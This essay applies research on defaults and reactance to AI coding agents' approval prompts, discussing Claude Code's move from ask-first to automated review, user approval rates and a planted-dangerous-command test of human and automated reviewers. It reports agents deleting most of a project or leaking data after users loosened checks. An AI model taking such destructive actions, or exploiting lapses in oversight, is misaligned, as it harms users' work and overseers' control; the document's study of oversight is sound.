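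Whether users leave a default selectively is more informative than how many leave it. Physicians chose the brand name ten times as often for Synthroid as for most other drugs, so they were plainly distinguishing between cases. Informed agent users would likewise turn approval prompts off more often on test projects than on projects where the agent can reach a live database. If users turned them off about equally often on both, habit would be the likelier explanation. A company could also check whether users sometimes turn prompts back on when an existing project gains access to something valuable, as informed users would.

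Asking users what the looser setting does would be more reliable than asking whether they made a deliberate choice. Several surgeons were wrong about their own prescribing, and self-flattery is less likely to distort answers to a factual question.

The company could test this more directly by randomly giving experienced new users either a standard ask-first default or one that interrupts only before actions that are hard to undo. Suppose 70 percent switch away from the standard default within a month. If only 25 percent switch away from the quieter one, most of those who left the standard default were reacting to the interruptions. If 65 percent do, they are probably switching out of habit or because they object to any prompts. The factual question could help separate those two groups, because people who object on principle should know what they have turned off.

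## Reactance and defaults set too strictly

Some users might turn off even a default that interrupted them only before the riskiest actions, because they dislike having someone else decide how careful they should be. Psychologists call this reactance, resistance to an option because it feels like a limit on one's freedom. Jack Brehm, an American psychologist, set out the theory in 1966. In his account, reactance starts when something threatens or removes a freedom that a person believes they have, meaning that they know about the option and feel able to take it. The person feels an urge to get the freedom back, often with some anger, and acts on that urge, typically by doing whatever the restriction discouraged.

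A default leaves every option open, so it can threaten a freedom but not remove it. People also leave defaults that don't suit them or that take effort to keep, and neither reason involves reactance. If a restaurant serves fruit by default, a diner who orders fries because they dislike fruit is following a preference. Reactance would be ordering fries despite liking fruit, because the restaurant presumed to choose for them.

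To look for reactance, suppose that a share a of people would pick an option with nothing preselected, and a share b end up with it when it is the default. Inertia, endorsement and the effort of switching raise b by some amount D, and reactance drives away a share R, so

b = a + D − R

If b is smaller than a, then R must be at least a − b, as long as D isn't negative. For an ask-first approval setting, D can be negative because answering prompts takes effort, so b could be smaller than a without any reactance. Another sign of reactance is overshooting, because someone who resents a strict default may move past the setting they would have chosen anyway, while someone who merely finds it too strict should stop there.

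In *Nudges that fail*, Sunstein (2017) lists reactance as one reason defaults disappoint the people who set them, but he thinks it is rare. This is consistent with the 2019 meta-analysis, in which clear reversals were rare. But reversals could also be rare if reactance were common and usually smaller than D, because it would then weaken many defaults without reversing them.

### Defaults compared with advice and rules

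Bruns and Perino (2023), in *The role of autonomy and reactance for nudging*, compared a recommendation, a default and a mandate as ways of getting people to do more for the climate. According to the literature review in van den Akker and Sunstein (2025), *Do people like financial nudges?*, people found the default more threatening to their freedom than the recommendation, and the mandate more threatening still. Reactance rose with the perceived threat. Brehm's theory predicts this order, but people can feel somewhat threatened by a default and still keep it.

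In an earlier experiment by Bruns and Perino (2021), a recommended contribution, a default contribution and a mandatory minimum each made people more likely to give the amount in question, but there was no evidence that the recommendation or the default changed the average contribution. The default worked less well on people who already had strong motives to give. In *Environmental Policy* (2019), a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, Bruns says that defaults can reduce these people's contributions relative to the other two methods. They may have resented the push, or they may equally have given less without resentment because they took the default amount to be enough.

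In a related laboratory experiment, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues told some participants that a default was meant to raise their climate contributions. The default still raised contributions, and disclosing its purpose made no significant difference, although disclosure should have weakened the default if people resist being steered. The researchers also measured anger and perceived threat to freedom, and found no evidence that either changed the effect of disclosure.

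*Experiencing default nudges* describes experiments in which people reported how a default felt after they had made a choice under it. Opt-out defaults led to more prosocial choices, and people felt no less autonomous or satisfied than those who had an opt-in default or no default. When real money was at stake, they rated the threat to their freedom slightly higher under the opt-out default, but did not object to it more. One weakness is that people answered after choosing, so those who rejected the default had already reasserted their freedom and may no longer have felt threatened.

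### Refusing what one would have chosen

The clearest evidence of people rejecting a default they would otherwise have followed comes from Arad and Rubinstein's *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies* (2018). They asked 1,117 students in Germany, Israel and the United States to imagine a workplace savings account that paid attractive interest but locked the money for ten years. Employees chose each month how much of their salary to save, up to 8 percent. A new arrangement would deduct the full 8 percent automatically until the employee canceled it.

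One group decided whether to join the arrangement. Two other groups learned that the government had required employers to enroll everyone, and decided whether to opt out. People in one of those two groups gave their opinions of the policy before deciding.

| Share who would be in the arrangement | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to join, no government involvement | 74% | 79% | 78% |
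| Enrolled by the government | 55% | 68% | 65% |
| Enrolled by the government, opinion asked first | 42% | 70% | 60% |

In every country, fewer people wanted the arrangement after the government had enrolled them, by 9 to 32 percentage points. The savings rate was 8 percent in all the groups, so a mismatch between that rate and the one people wanted can't explain the gap. Opting out also took no effort, since people did it on a questionnaire. Even among students who would have joined on their own, 59 percent in Germany, 42 percent in the United States and 26 percent in Israel disliked the government's policy.

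But these were students making hypothetical decisions. In a real workplace, an employee who wants to opt out may never send the instruction, so inertia could hide much of this resistance. Arad and Rubinstein also inferred reactance from the choices without measuring anger or a sense of lost freedom. The government's involvement might have made some students doubt that the account was a good deal, which would be a judgment about the government's motives rather than reactance.

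In another of their studies, a government required workplace cafeterias to play music that made people choose healthier food without realizing it. Almost everyone agreed with the goal, but 31 to 45 percent disliked the method. Fear of manipulation was the strongest reason in Germany and Israel. In the United States, people worried more about personal responsibility and where such policies might lead. Israeli and American students objected less when an employer did the same thing, but it made no difference to German students.

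Van den Akker and Sunstein found milder attitudes among 1,891 Australian adults, who rated financial interventions such as spending feedback on a scale from 1 to 5. Average approval was 3.5, and participants were neutral on average about how manipulative the interventions seemed. Explaining how an intervention worked changed none of the ratings. Participants were slightly less willing to use the interventions if their bank proposed them (3.20, compared with 3.26).

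People with more financial knowledge were less willing to use these interventions, although they found them less manipulative. They may have felt that they didn't need the help. Researchers who asked only about willingness could have mistaken this reluctance for reactance.

Attitudes toward a default also depend heavily on its purpose. Sunstein (2015), in *Which Nudges Do People Like?*, reports that majorities of Americans disapproved of twelve hypothetical nudges, including seven defaults, but supported 22 others like those democratic governments have adopted or seriously considered. Few people seem to object to defaults as such.

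### Warning people about a default

If reactance to defaults were common, telling people about a default should make it backfire. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Warning* with advance directives, documents stating what treatment people want if they become too ill to speak for themselves. The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers, with an average age of about 50. The article gives their number as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another.

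Participants filled in a hypothetical directive covering their overall goal and five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube. The form preselected either comfort or living as long as possible. Some participants learned beforehand that researchers had randomly assigned a default, and others learned this only afterward. Everyone then filled in the form again with nothing preselected. The table shows the share who chose comfort, averaged across the five treatments.

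| When people learned about the default | Comfort default | Life-prolonging default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After choosing | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| After choosing, on the second form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

A little over half of the effect therefore remained after a warning. Among people who were warned, the default had a statistically significant effect on the average of the five treatments, but dialysis was the only individual treatment for which the effect was significant.

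The individual figures suggest that reactance did not cause the smaller gap. Reactance should push people away from whichever default they have, but people who knew about the comfort default chose comfort slightly more often than those who didn't (50.7 compared with 46.9 percent). Under both defaults, the warning also reduced the share who left the decision to somebody else from about 28 percent to about 22 percent, and most of the additional people who decided for themselves seem to have leaned toward comfort.

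The default did not affect the overall goal. Roughly 80 percent chose comfort whichever option the form preselected, presumably because they already knew what they wanted. Loewenstein and colleagues note that in an earlier study of real directives, with less educated patients, defaults did strongly affect the overall goal.

The warning also said that other people had the opposite default, so nobody had reason to read their own default as advice or an attempt to control them. A warning such as "we preselected this because we think it is best for you" might provoke more resistance, though Loewenstein and colleagues expect it to strengthen the default.

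### Defaults far from what people want

A strict default can fail without anyone resenting it. Sunstein thinks strong existing preferences are one of the two main reasons defaults fail, and he cites two studies in which a strict default did badly. In one, economists lowered the default thermostat settings in offices of the OECD, an international economic organization. A small cut lowered the temperatures employees chose by more than a larger cut did. In the other, a British pension plan set a default contribution of 12 percent of pay, and most employees switched to a different rate.

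The thermostat result sounds like a rebellion, but ordinary discomfort can produce it. Suppose that a cut of c degrees leaves a share s of employees comfortable enough to do nothing, and that everyone else returns the thermostat to its old setting. The average temperature then falls by

c·s

The table uses invented shares.

| Cut in the default | Share who leave it alone | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
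| 0.5 degrees | 95% | 0.48 degrees |
| 1 degree | 90% | 0.90 degrees |
| 2 degrees | 30% | 0.60 degrees |
| 3 degrees | 5% | 0.15 degrees |

In this example, the larger cuts achieve less because too many people undo them, but nobody is angry or turns the heat up further than before. The weaker results from large cuts are therefore not evidence of reactance. Such evidence would be employees who set their thermostats above the old temperature, or who reversed a cut that management had ordered but put up with the same cut when a heating fault caused it.

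Preference explains the pension plan results even more easily. An employee who earns £30,000 and wants to save 5 percent would lose an extra £175 of pay a month at a 12 percent rate, before tax relief, which is enough to justify filling in a form or making a phone call. The loss is also immediate, so present bias pushes savers out of a default that is too high, even though it keeps them in one that is too low. If employees had resented the default, some should have contributed less than they would have chosen without one, but detecting that would take a comparison group with no default.

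By contrast, most employees could probably tolerate Britain's minimum contribution of 8 percent, which may be one reason few opted out when it rose to that level.

For agents, this means that a stricter approval setting can protect users less. Suppose that asking before every command would catch all serious mistakes, but only 30 percent of users would keep the setting. Asking only before actions that are hard to undo might catch 70 percent of serious mistakes, and 90 percent of users might keep that setting. Across all users, the milder setting would then catch 63 percent of serious mistakes and the stricter one 30 percent, even if no user resents either setting.

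### Interruption or resentment

A programmer who complains that an agent keeps asking may be objecting to the time the prompts take or to the agent having to ask at all. A permission prompt doesn't obviously limit the user's freedom, because it restricts the agent, and the user can approve the command or run it personally. Of the usual settings, asking each time gives the user the most say, so reactance theory gives little reason to expect users to resent an ask-first default that is easy to change.

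Resentment seems more likely in a few situations. Someone who has just told the agent to delete the old branches may feel second-guessed when asked to approve the deletion. Someone whose employer has locked the agent in an ask-first mode can't choose another, which makes the setting a mandate. Automated review can also cause resentment by blocking a command the user wants.

If interruption is the problem, the company should make prompts rarer or quicker to answer, since a friendlier explanation won't help a user who spends six minutes a day on them. If users instead resent having the setting chosen for them, halving the number of prompts may achieve little, because each remaining prompt still reminds them that somebody else made the choice. Letting new users pick the setting, or making it clear that they can change it, would probably do more.

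A company could separate the two by randomly varying the number of prompts and the wording of the notice that introduces the setting. One notice would say that the company has set the agent to ask first, and the other would say that the user decides how often it asks. The setting would be equally easy to change in every group. The table shows invented results for the share of users who leave within a month.

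| Prompts a day | Notice | If interruption is the cause | If resentment is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Company has decided | 70% | 70% |
| 60 | User decides | 70% | 30% |
| 15 | Company has decided | 25% | 70% |
| 15 | User decides | 25% | 30% |

Real results would probably fall between the two columns. Knowing which setting users choose when they leave the default would help to interpret those results. Automated review already removes most interruptions, so users who go straight to bypass mode may be choosing a looser setting than they need out of resentment. They may also want to avoid the reviewer's mistaken blocks, so the company would need to ask them why they switched.

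Becker (2025), writing for the Technical University of Munich, describes experiments in which people focused more on their personal losses when a new public rule was coming than when they believed it was already in force. If approval settings work the same way, resentment should peak when a company or employer tightens the setting and then fade, while the time lost to prompts keeps adding up. However, the experiments concerned rules that benefit society as a whole, and a programmer may see no such benefit in a prompt.

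No published study appears to have measured reactance to an agent's permission prompts. Counting how many users switch the prompts off doesn't measure it, because users may do so either out of reactance or because the prompts slow them down. A company could easily measure it by asking a random sample of users, right after a prompt, how much it limited their freedom, how angry it made them and how much it slowed them down.

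## What agent users did when asking first was the default

Most of the public evidence on how people treat an ask-first default comes from Claude Code, which asked for approval by default until 14 August 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has published figures on how often users approved prompts, refused them and turned them off. It cited many of these figures when announcing a looser default, so it had a reason to pick numbers that made manual approval look ineffective.

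### Auto-approval and experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers interactive sessions by people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of their sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Anthropic did not release automated review until March, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), so in the sessions without manual approval, probably neither the user nor a second model checked actions before they ran.

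The percentages are shares of sessions, so they don't show how many people turned the prompts off. Someone who auto-approves on a hobby project but not at work has sessions in both groups. The most experienced group is also unusual. Nobody in the study could have had an account for more than about five months, so reaching 750 sessions took an average of at least five a day.

The rise is slow for a setting that takes seconds to change. If the figures came from a single group of users who never turned prompts back on, going from 20 to 40 percent between the 50th and the 750th session would mean that a user who still had prompts had about a 1 in 2,400 chance of turning them off in any given session. The earlier cost model predicts that users would switch much sooner, since someone who spends six minutes a day on prompts can make up for the effort of switching within the first morning. The model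 fits newcomers better, because a fifth of their sessions already ran without approval. Perhaps the people whom prompts bothered most turned them off almost at once. The rest may have found them tolerable, never thought about the setting, or permanently approved enough commands that few prompts remained.

The rise could also have happened without anyone changing a setting. Suppose 20 of 100 newcomers auto-approve everything and 80 answer prompts. If all 20 keep using the product and 50 of the 80 quit, auto-approvers make up 40 percent of those who remain. A difference in dropout rates that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise. Heavy users may also have been more willing to auto-approve from their first day. Anthropic could rule out both possibilities by following the same people over time, but the published curve groups sessions by how experienced the user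 was at the time of each session.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. People with around 10 sessions did so in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. A turn is the agent's work from the user's instruction until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action to watching and intervening when necessary.

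Part of this increase is almost automatic, because a user who gets a prompt can redirect the agent there and has less need to interrupt, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. If only the mix of sessions had changed, with auto-approval rising from 20 to 40 percent of turns, users would have to interrupt 21 percent of auto-approved turns and only 1 percent of the others to produce the two averages. So experienced users probably interrupted more often in both kinds of session. They may have been watching more closely, or, as Anthropic acknowledges, they may have given the agent harder tasks that needed more human input.

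Most interruptions appear to have been ordinary steering. Anthropic's own model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but none of the common reasons was specifically about danger.

Interrupting an agent is also a poor substitute for an approval prompt when an action is hard to undo, because the user has to be watching and react before the command finishes, and a deletion can finish in less than a second. Interrupting works much better when an agent is heading in the wrong direction over several minutes.

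### What users had loosened by June 2026

Anthropic published a second set of figures on 7 August, when it announced the new default. The figures measure different things, and it is not always clear what the percentages are out of.

| Figure | What it counts | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 97% approved | Permission prompts | The period, and how far heavy users dominate |
| 61% approved | Plans that the agent presented before starting work | Whether asking for a revision counts as a rejection |
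| 49.5% | Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing shell commands, as of June 2026 | What makes a user "active" |
| 62% | Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Which users, over what period, and how many did each |
| 25% | Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | The period, and how many people the sessions came from |

The last figure could describe a small group. If people who use bypass mode each run five times as many sessions as other users, 6 percent of users would account for about a quarter of the sessions.

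The figure on shell rules has the opposite problem, because a rule can be narrow and harmless. Anthropic adds that 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent had rules for interpreters such as Python, which permit nearly as much. If those are percentages of all active command-line users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are percentages of rule writers, just under a quarter of active users had a very broad rule. Either way, a large minority had removed most of the protection without necessarily changing the approval setting. Anthropic says the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

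Whether the ask-first default was sticky therefore depends on the measure. Three-quarters of interactive sessions did not start in bypass mode, which makes the default look fairly sticky, though some of those sessions used automated review. But at least 62 percent of users had tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and some of the rest had probably written rules of their own. As predicted in earlier sections, people kept the default setting while standing grants removed much of its effect.

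The data can't show whether effort or inertia was the main cause. Telling them apart would require comparing how many prompts heavy and light users answer before they leave the default. Anthropic's curve is plotted by number of sessions, so it doesn't separate people who reached their hundredth session in three weeks from people who took five months.

### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Anthropic argues that users who approve 97 percent of prompts are often clicking without reading, and points out that the same users reject 39 percent of plans. Its March figure for prompt approvals was 93 percent, so refusals may have fallen by more than half in a few months, although the company doesn't say which period or users either approval rate covers.

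A careful user might also approve 97 percent of prompts. In the February study, only 0.8 percent of agent actions on Anthropic's programming interface, which businesses use to build their own agents, appeared irreversible. If a similar share of the commands programmers see is irreversible, someone who refused only those would approve more than 99 percent. At 60 prompts a day, a 3 percent refusal rate is still nearly two refusals a day, and users may have found those refusals useful for redirecting the agent even when the proposed action wasn't dangerous.

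The comparison with plans is also weak evidence of inattention. Users often have views on how a whole task should be done, so rejecting a plan may mean only that they want a different approach. A prompt to run the project's tests gives them nothing to disagree with. Since users don't approve everything, the question is whether they would notice the rare prompt that deserved a refusal. Only an experiment with planted commands can answer that. In Anthropic's study, paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands and missed more as a session went on.

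### Trust and habit

Anthropic has offered two explanations of its users' behavior. In February it wrote that the gradual rise in auto-approval suggested "a steady accumulation of trust", and in August that manual review can become habitual. Both can be true, since the first is about people who turn prompts off and the second is about people who keep answering them. But users who trust the agent because it has performed well are acting on evidence, while those who approve out of habit may not have noticed what it does.

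For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could usually choose several answers.

| Answer | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve them by default | 20.6% |
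| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| I refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time | 22.4% |

Most of these people say they still distinguish risky requests from routine ones, as users with well-founded trust would. Fifty-seven percent said they were more likely to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted. Others described habit. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but kept seeing similar requests and "stopped caring".

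People tend to overstate how careful they are, so probably fewer than 47.7 percent read requests carefully, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third have become less careful. They recruited through their own contacts, social media and online forums, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. They also can't compare users of different agents, so the answers don't show what Claude Code users in particular were thinking.

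Salerno and colleagues warn companies not to treat repeated approval as a preference. Someone who has approved a kind of command 50 times may have wanted it each time, or may have been tired, in a hurry or no longer reading. Software that learned from those approvals and stopped asking would treat fatigue as permanent permission. The warning applies to Wu and colleagues' system, which predicts a user's permission decisions from past ones. Its accuracy in matching earlier answers is less useful if some of those answers were careless.

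In an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarize, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions under one of three systems: approving each action, automated review, or rules they wrote in advance about acceptable consequences. People who could write rules mostly set them to "ask", so they still had to decide at the moment of action. Those rules blocked less overreach than either of the other systems, and in most cases where the agent overstepped, a person had explicitly approved the action. Many people apparently like the idea of being asked but make less use of the chance to refuse.

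### Reviewers who kept reviewing

Code review provides a longer record of the same problem and follows the same people over time. When an agent proposes a change to a shared project, it opens a pull request, which a person can approve, comment on or send back for changes. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

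| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The pooled figures give more weight to prolific reviewers, but the change was widespread. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less approving, and the rest did not change. Because this comparison follows individuals, the departure of dissatisfied reviewers can't easily explain the shift toward approval.

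Reviewers had not simply become more lenient either. In January 2025, they approved 30.7 percent of agents' pull requests and 37.8 percent of those written by people in the same projects. By June, the rate for people had fallen to 29.1 percent, and the rate for agents was about 10 points higher. The size of agents' pull requests barely changed over the period.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned that agents' code was good, a growing backlog may have pushed them toward approval, or they may have become habituated. They favor habituation, partly because reviewers commented less as they approved more. But better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and the companies behind all four of the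 main agents in the data updated them during 2025. Better agents would also explain why approval rose for agents' code and not for people's.

The median wait for a reviewer's response also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This fits a backlog better than reflexive approval, though reviewers with long queues may also spend less time on each item. The study therefore shows that experienced reviewers approve agents' work more readily, but it can't show whether they are wrong to do so. Researchers could test this by checking whether the changes each person approved later had more defects than those they approved earlier.

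Code review is also more deliberate than answering a permission prompt. Even in their latest reviews, these people approved fewer than half of the pull requests, and nobody's work stopped every few seconds to wait for them. If scrutiny declines even in code review, it probably declines faster at permission prompts, but the study doesn't measure that. Claude Code accounted for less than 2 percent of the reviews.

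### The cost of being interrupted

People may also turn prompts off just to get on with their work. One of Salerno's interviewees said that approving actions defeats the purpose of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, three hours before a deadline, stopped reading the agent's work and only tested the result.

Anthropic's February figures on businesses' agents also suggest that the number of steps matters. A person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler, so involvement fell as the work got harder. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, though experienced users may also take on more of the complex tasks. Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions and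 found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper limits.

In August, Anthropic added that developers using automated review on its business plans submit about 25 percent more pull requests. These developers had opted in, and productive developers may have been more likely to opt in, so the figure doesn't show how much time they had lost to the prompts. According to the same announcement, the payroll company Gusto adopted automated review because prompts were pushing its engineers toward turning off permission checks altogether.

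Reports of agent failures give some idea of how people come to loosen their approval settings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of file misuse by 13 agent products, which had lost, damaged or leaked data or had a flaw that could let this happen. A lack of effective user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not reveal what the command would do, with a few reports involving both. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection just so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The protection stayed off after that task, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

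The prompts can also encourage users to grant overly broad permission. Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project. Codex displayed a long shell script and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the user can. A user who accepted would have approved far more than the one-word change.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive users to always allow requests. The reports fit this explanation but can't establish it, because people seldom write in public about an agent that asked too often and caused no damage. The reports also can't show how much riskier automatic approval is. Automatic approval played a part in 28 percent of them, close to the 25 percent of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the reports cover many products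 over two years and include flaws that hadn't harmed anyone.

All four explanations probably contribute. The time lost to interruptions best explains why people write broad rules or turn prompts off, because doing so saves time immediately and affects future work. Habit better explains why people who still get prompts answer them carelessly. Well-founded trust must also account for some of the change, since agents were improving. At Anthropic, the success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times per session they had to step in fell from 5.4 to 3.3. We don't know how many dissatisfied users left.

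### The default reversed

When Claude Code began starting new sessions in automated review on 14 August, the change first covered Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans.

Anthropic had already made the old default look less like a recommendation. In March, when it introduced an alternative, it called the ask-first setting "purposefully conservative". The setting was named "default" until early July, when Anthropic renamed it "Manual" throughout the product. A new user might have taken a mode called "default" as the normal way to work, while "Manual" sounds like extra effort. When Anthropic announced the new default, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that he and his team had used automated review exclusively for months, according to Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default*.

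The company switched only people who had never set a default, and notified them in the product. Nothing changed for teams whose administrator had set a default. At that point, enterprise customers and people who used Claude Code through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider still had to opt in.

Anthropic does not appear to have published how many of the people moved to automated review went back to manual approval. Its August announcement came a week before the switch, so it could not include that number, and the October update doesn't give it. Anthropic also hasn't said how many people used automated review by choice before the switch, which is the figure needed to calculate a default effect.

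Some people who had set their own default were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Their answers would be nearly as useful, because the question was close to an active choice, but the answers would need to be sorted by previous setting. A person who had set Manual mode and one who had set bypass mode could both get the offer, and accepting it would loosen the first person's setting and tighten the second's. Counting the two together would hide whether the new default had made users more or less cautious overall.

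A simple comparison of July with September would be misleading because several things changed within a week. Automated review uses extra computation for each action, and on 7 August Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on these plans for that computation. The company also published its evidence that the mode was safer, and its staff recommended it. If use rose afterward, the new default would explain only part of the increase.

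The staggered schedule allows a better comparison. Enterprise customers kept the old default for a time after 14 August, so Anthropic could compare how much the use of automated review grew on plans that had switched with how much it grew on plans that hadn't yet. Güntürkün and colleagues used this method to study organ donation laws. But enterprise administrators often set the mode for their staff, which makes the two groups less alike.

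Anthropic could avoid that problem by comparing the first week of customers who joined on the same plan in late July and in late August, much as Madrian and Shea compared employees hired before and after a pension plan changed. The July customers would be useful only for their first weeks, because the company also moved those who had not chosen a setting to the new default. The price change and the publicity would still complicate the comparison. Randomly assigning new users to one default or the other would remove both complications, but neither the studies of agent approval described above nor Anthropic's published usage figures are based on random assignment.

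On 22 October, Anthropic said that starting the following week, it would make automated review the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organizations.

There is less published evidence about the people the October extension reaches. The figures on approvals, shell rules and bypass mode all come from Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers who may answer dozens of prompts a day. Someone who uses a Claude app to organize documents or draft messages may get only a few, so the old default probably took little of that person's time and caused less habituation. That person also has fewer occasions to think about the setting, and will probably stay in automated review without having decided to. The case against the old default is therefore weakest for the people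 Anthropic moved last, who are probably also the most likely to keep the new one through inertia.

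## Whether a cautious approval default is worth keeping, and what would make it last

A company that picks one default for everyone, as Anthropic did in August, can't judge it by how many people keep it, because some of them want it and others never looked at the setting. Economists have studied which defaults serve people best, mostly in retirement plans. Their answers depend on how much people's needs differ, how badly people procrastinate, and who knows more about the choice.

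### When to set a default and when to make people choose

In the model of Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, an employee starts at a default savings rate. Moving to the ideal rate takes an effort c, which varies because some days are busier than others. Each day of waiting causes a loss L, which grows with the gap between the default and the ideal rate. Waiting can be sensible, since tomorrow may be quieter. An employee who acts on the first day when the effort is below some cutoff c* has an expected total loss of

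E(c | c < c*) + L × P(c > c*) / P(c < c*)

The part before the plus sign is the average effort on the day the employee acts, and the rest is what the employee loses while waiting. Present bias lowers the cutoff, so biased employees wait for an unusually easy day.

Suppose the effort is equally likely to be anything from 15 to 105 minutes. Making everyone choose at once then takes 60 minutes on average. The table shows the average total loss, in minutes, when people can wait.

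| Daily loss from the default | No present bias (β = 1) | β = 0.7 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 40 | 43 | 58 |
| 45 minutes | 60 | 66 | 92 |
| 90 minutes | 60 | 60 | 93 |
| 210 minutes | 60 | 60 | 60 |

People without present bias never do worse by being free to wait. For biased people, the most harmful default is a moderately bad one, which wastes their time every day without being bad enough to make them act. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the best policy is one of three:

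- If people want similar things and rarely procrastinate, set a default in the middle of what they want.
- If people procrastinate badly, make them choose, even if their needs differ only a little.
- If people want very different things but procrastinate less, set the default at one end of the range. It suits some people, and the rest find it so bad that they leave at once.

Other economists agree that no single rule always works. Bernheim and Mueller-Gastell (2020), in *Optimal Default Options*, find that a weighted version of "minimize opt-outs" is approximately right when the person setting the default and the people choosing agree on what the option is worth. Goldin and Reck (2022), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, find that the best policy favors minimizing opt-outs if people keep a default because of a real preference, but favors getting people to choose if they keep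 it by mistake. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, conclude that almost any default savings rate could be best under some theory of why people keep it.

The evidence for requiring a choice comes mainly from the employer described earlier, whose new hires had to state a savings rate by a deadline. About 95 percent returned the form, probably because it came in a packet with legally required forms. Their enrollment rate was at first 28 points higher than that of people hired a year later, who had to phone to join. The gap shrank to 17 points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. The deadline doesn't seem to have made people careless, since their savings rates were close to those the later hires reached after 30 months. But the employer switched from paper forms to a phone system when it dropped the deadline, so Carroll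 and colleagues can't separate the effect of the deadline from that of the paperwork.

### Applying the theory to agents

Agent users differ a lot in what their agents can damage, which is a reason to avoid a single middle setting.

Ask-first looks like an extreme default. It suits occasional users but annoys heavy users enough that they quickly switch away from it. In the model, everyone who leaves a default switches to the option best for them. But an agent user who leaves without learning anything may end up in bypass mode.

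Requiring a choice has a related problem. Carroll and colleagues recommend it for savings rates, because employees know their own budgets, but prefer a default for investments, which most employees choose badly. The right approval setting depends both on what the agent can reach, which the user knows, and on how often agents make serious mistakes, which the company knows. A company could therefore require new users to answer factual questions, such as whether the agent can change customer data or delete colleagues' work, and use the answers to pick the setting. Users could still change it.

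The retirement model also counts only the employee's own losses, while an agent can delete a colleague's branches. In the earlier cost model, a user leaves ask-first when the extra trouble this causes is less than 330 seconds a day. If colleagues bear two-thirds of that trouble, the user leaves whenever the total is below 990 seconds. This is a good argument for a stricter default than users would choose for themselves, if the stricter default prevents the harm.

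### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic tested this before it changed the default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, and automated review blocked 89 percent of them. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown.

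| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Automated review missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those (about 5 percent). If equally inattentive people had checked every command that automated review allowed, the share stopped would have risen only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, though the testers who got through that many prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even if habituation caused the whole drop, it explains less than half of the problem, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved five out of six dangerous commands. They may not have understood the commands, or may not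 have cared what happened in a test environment.

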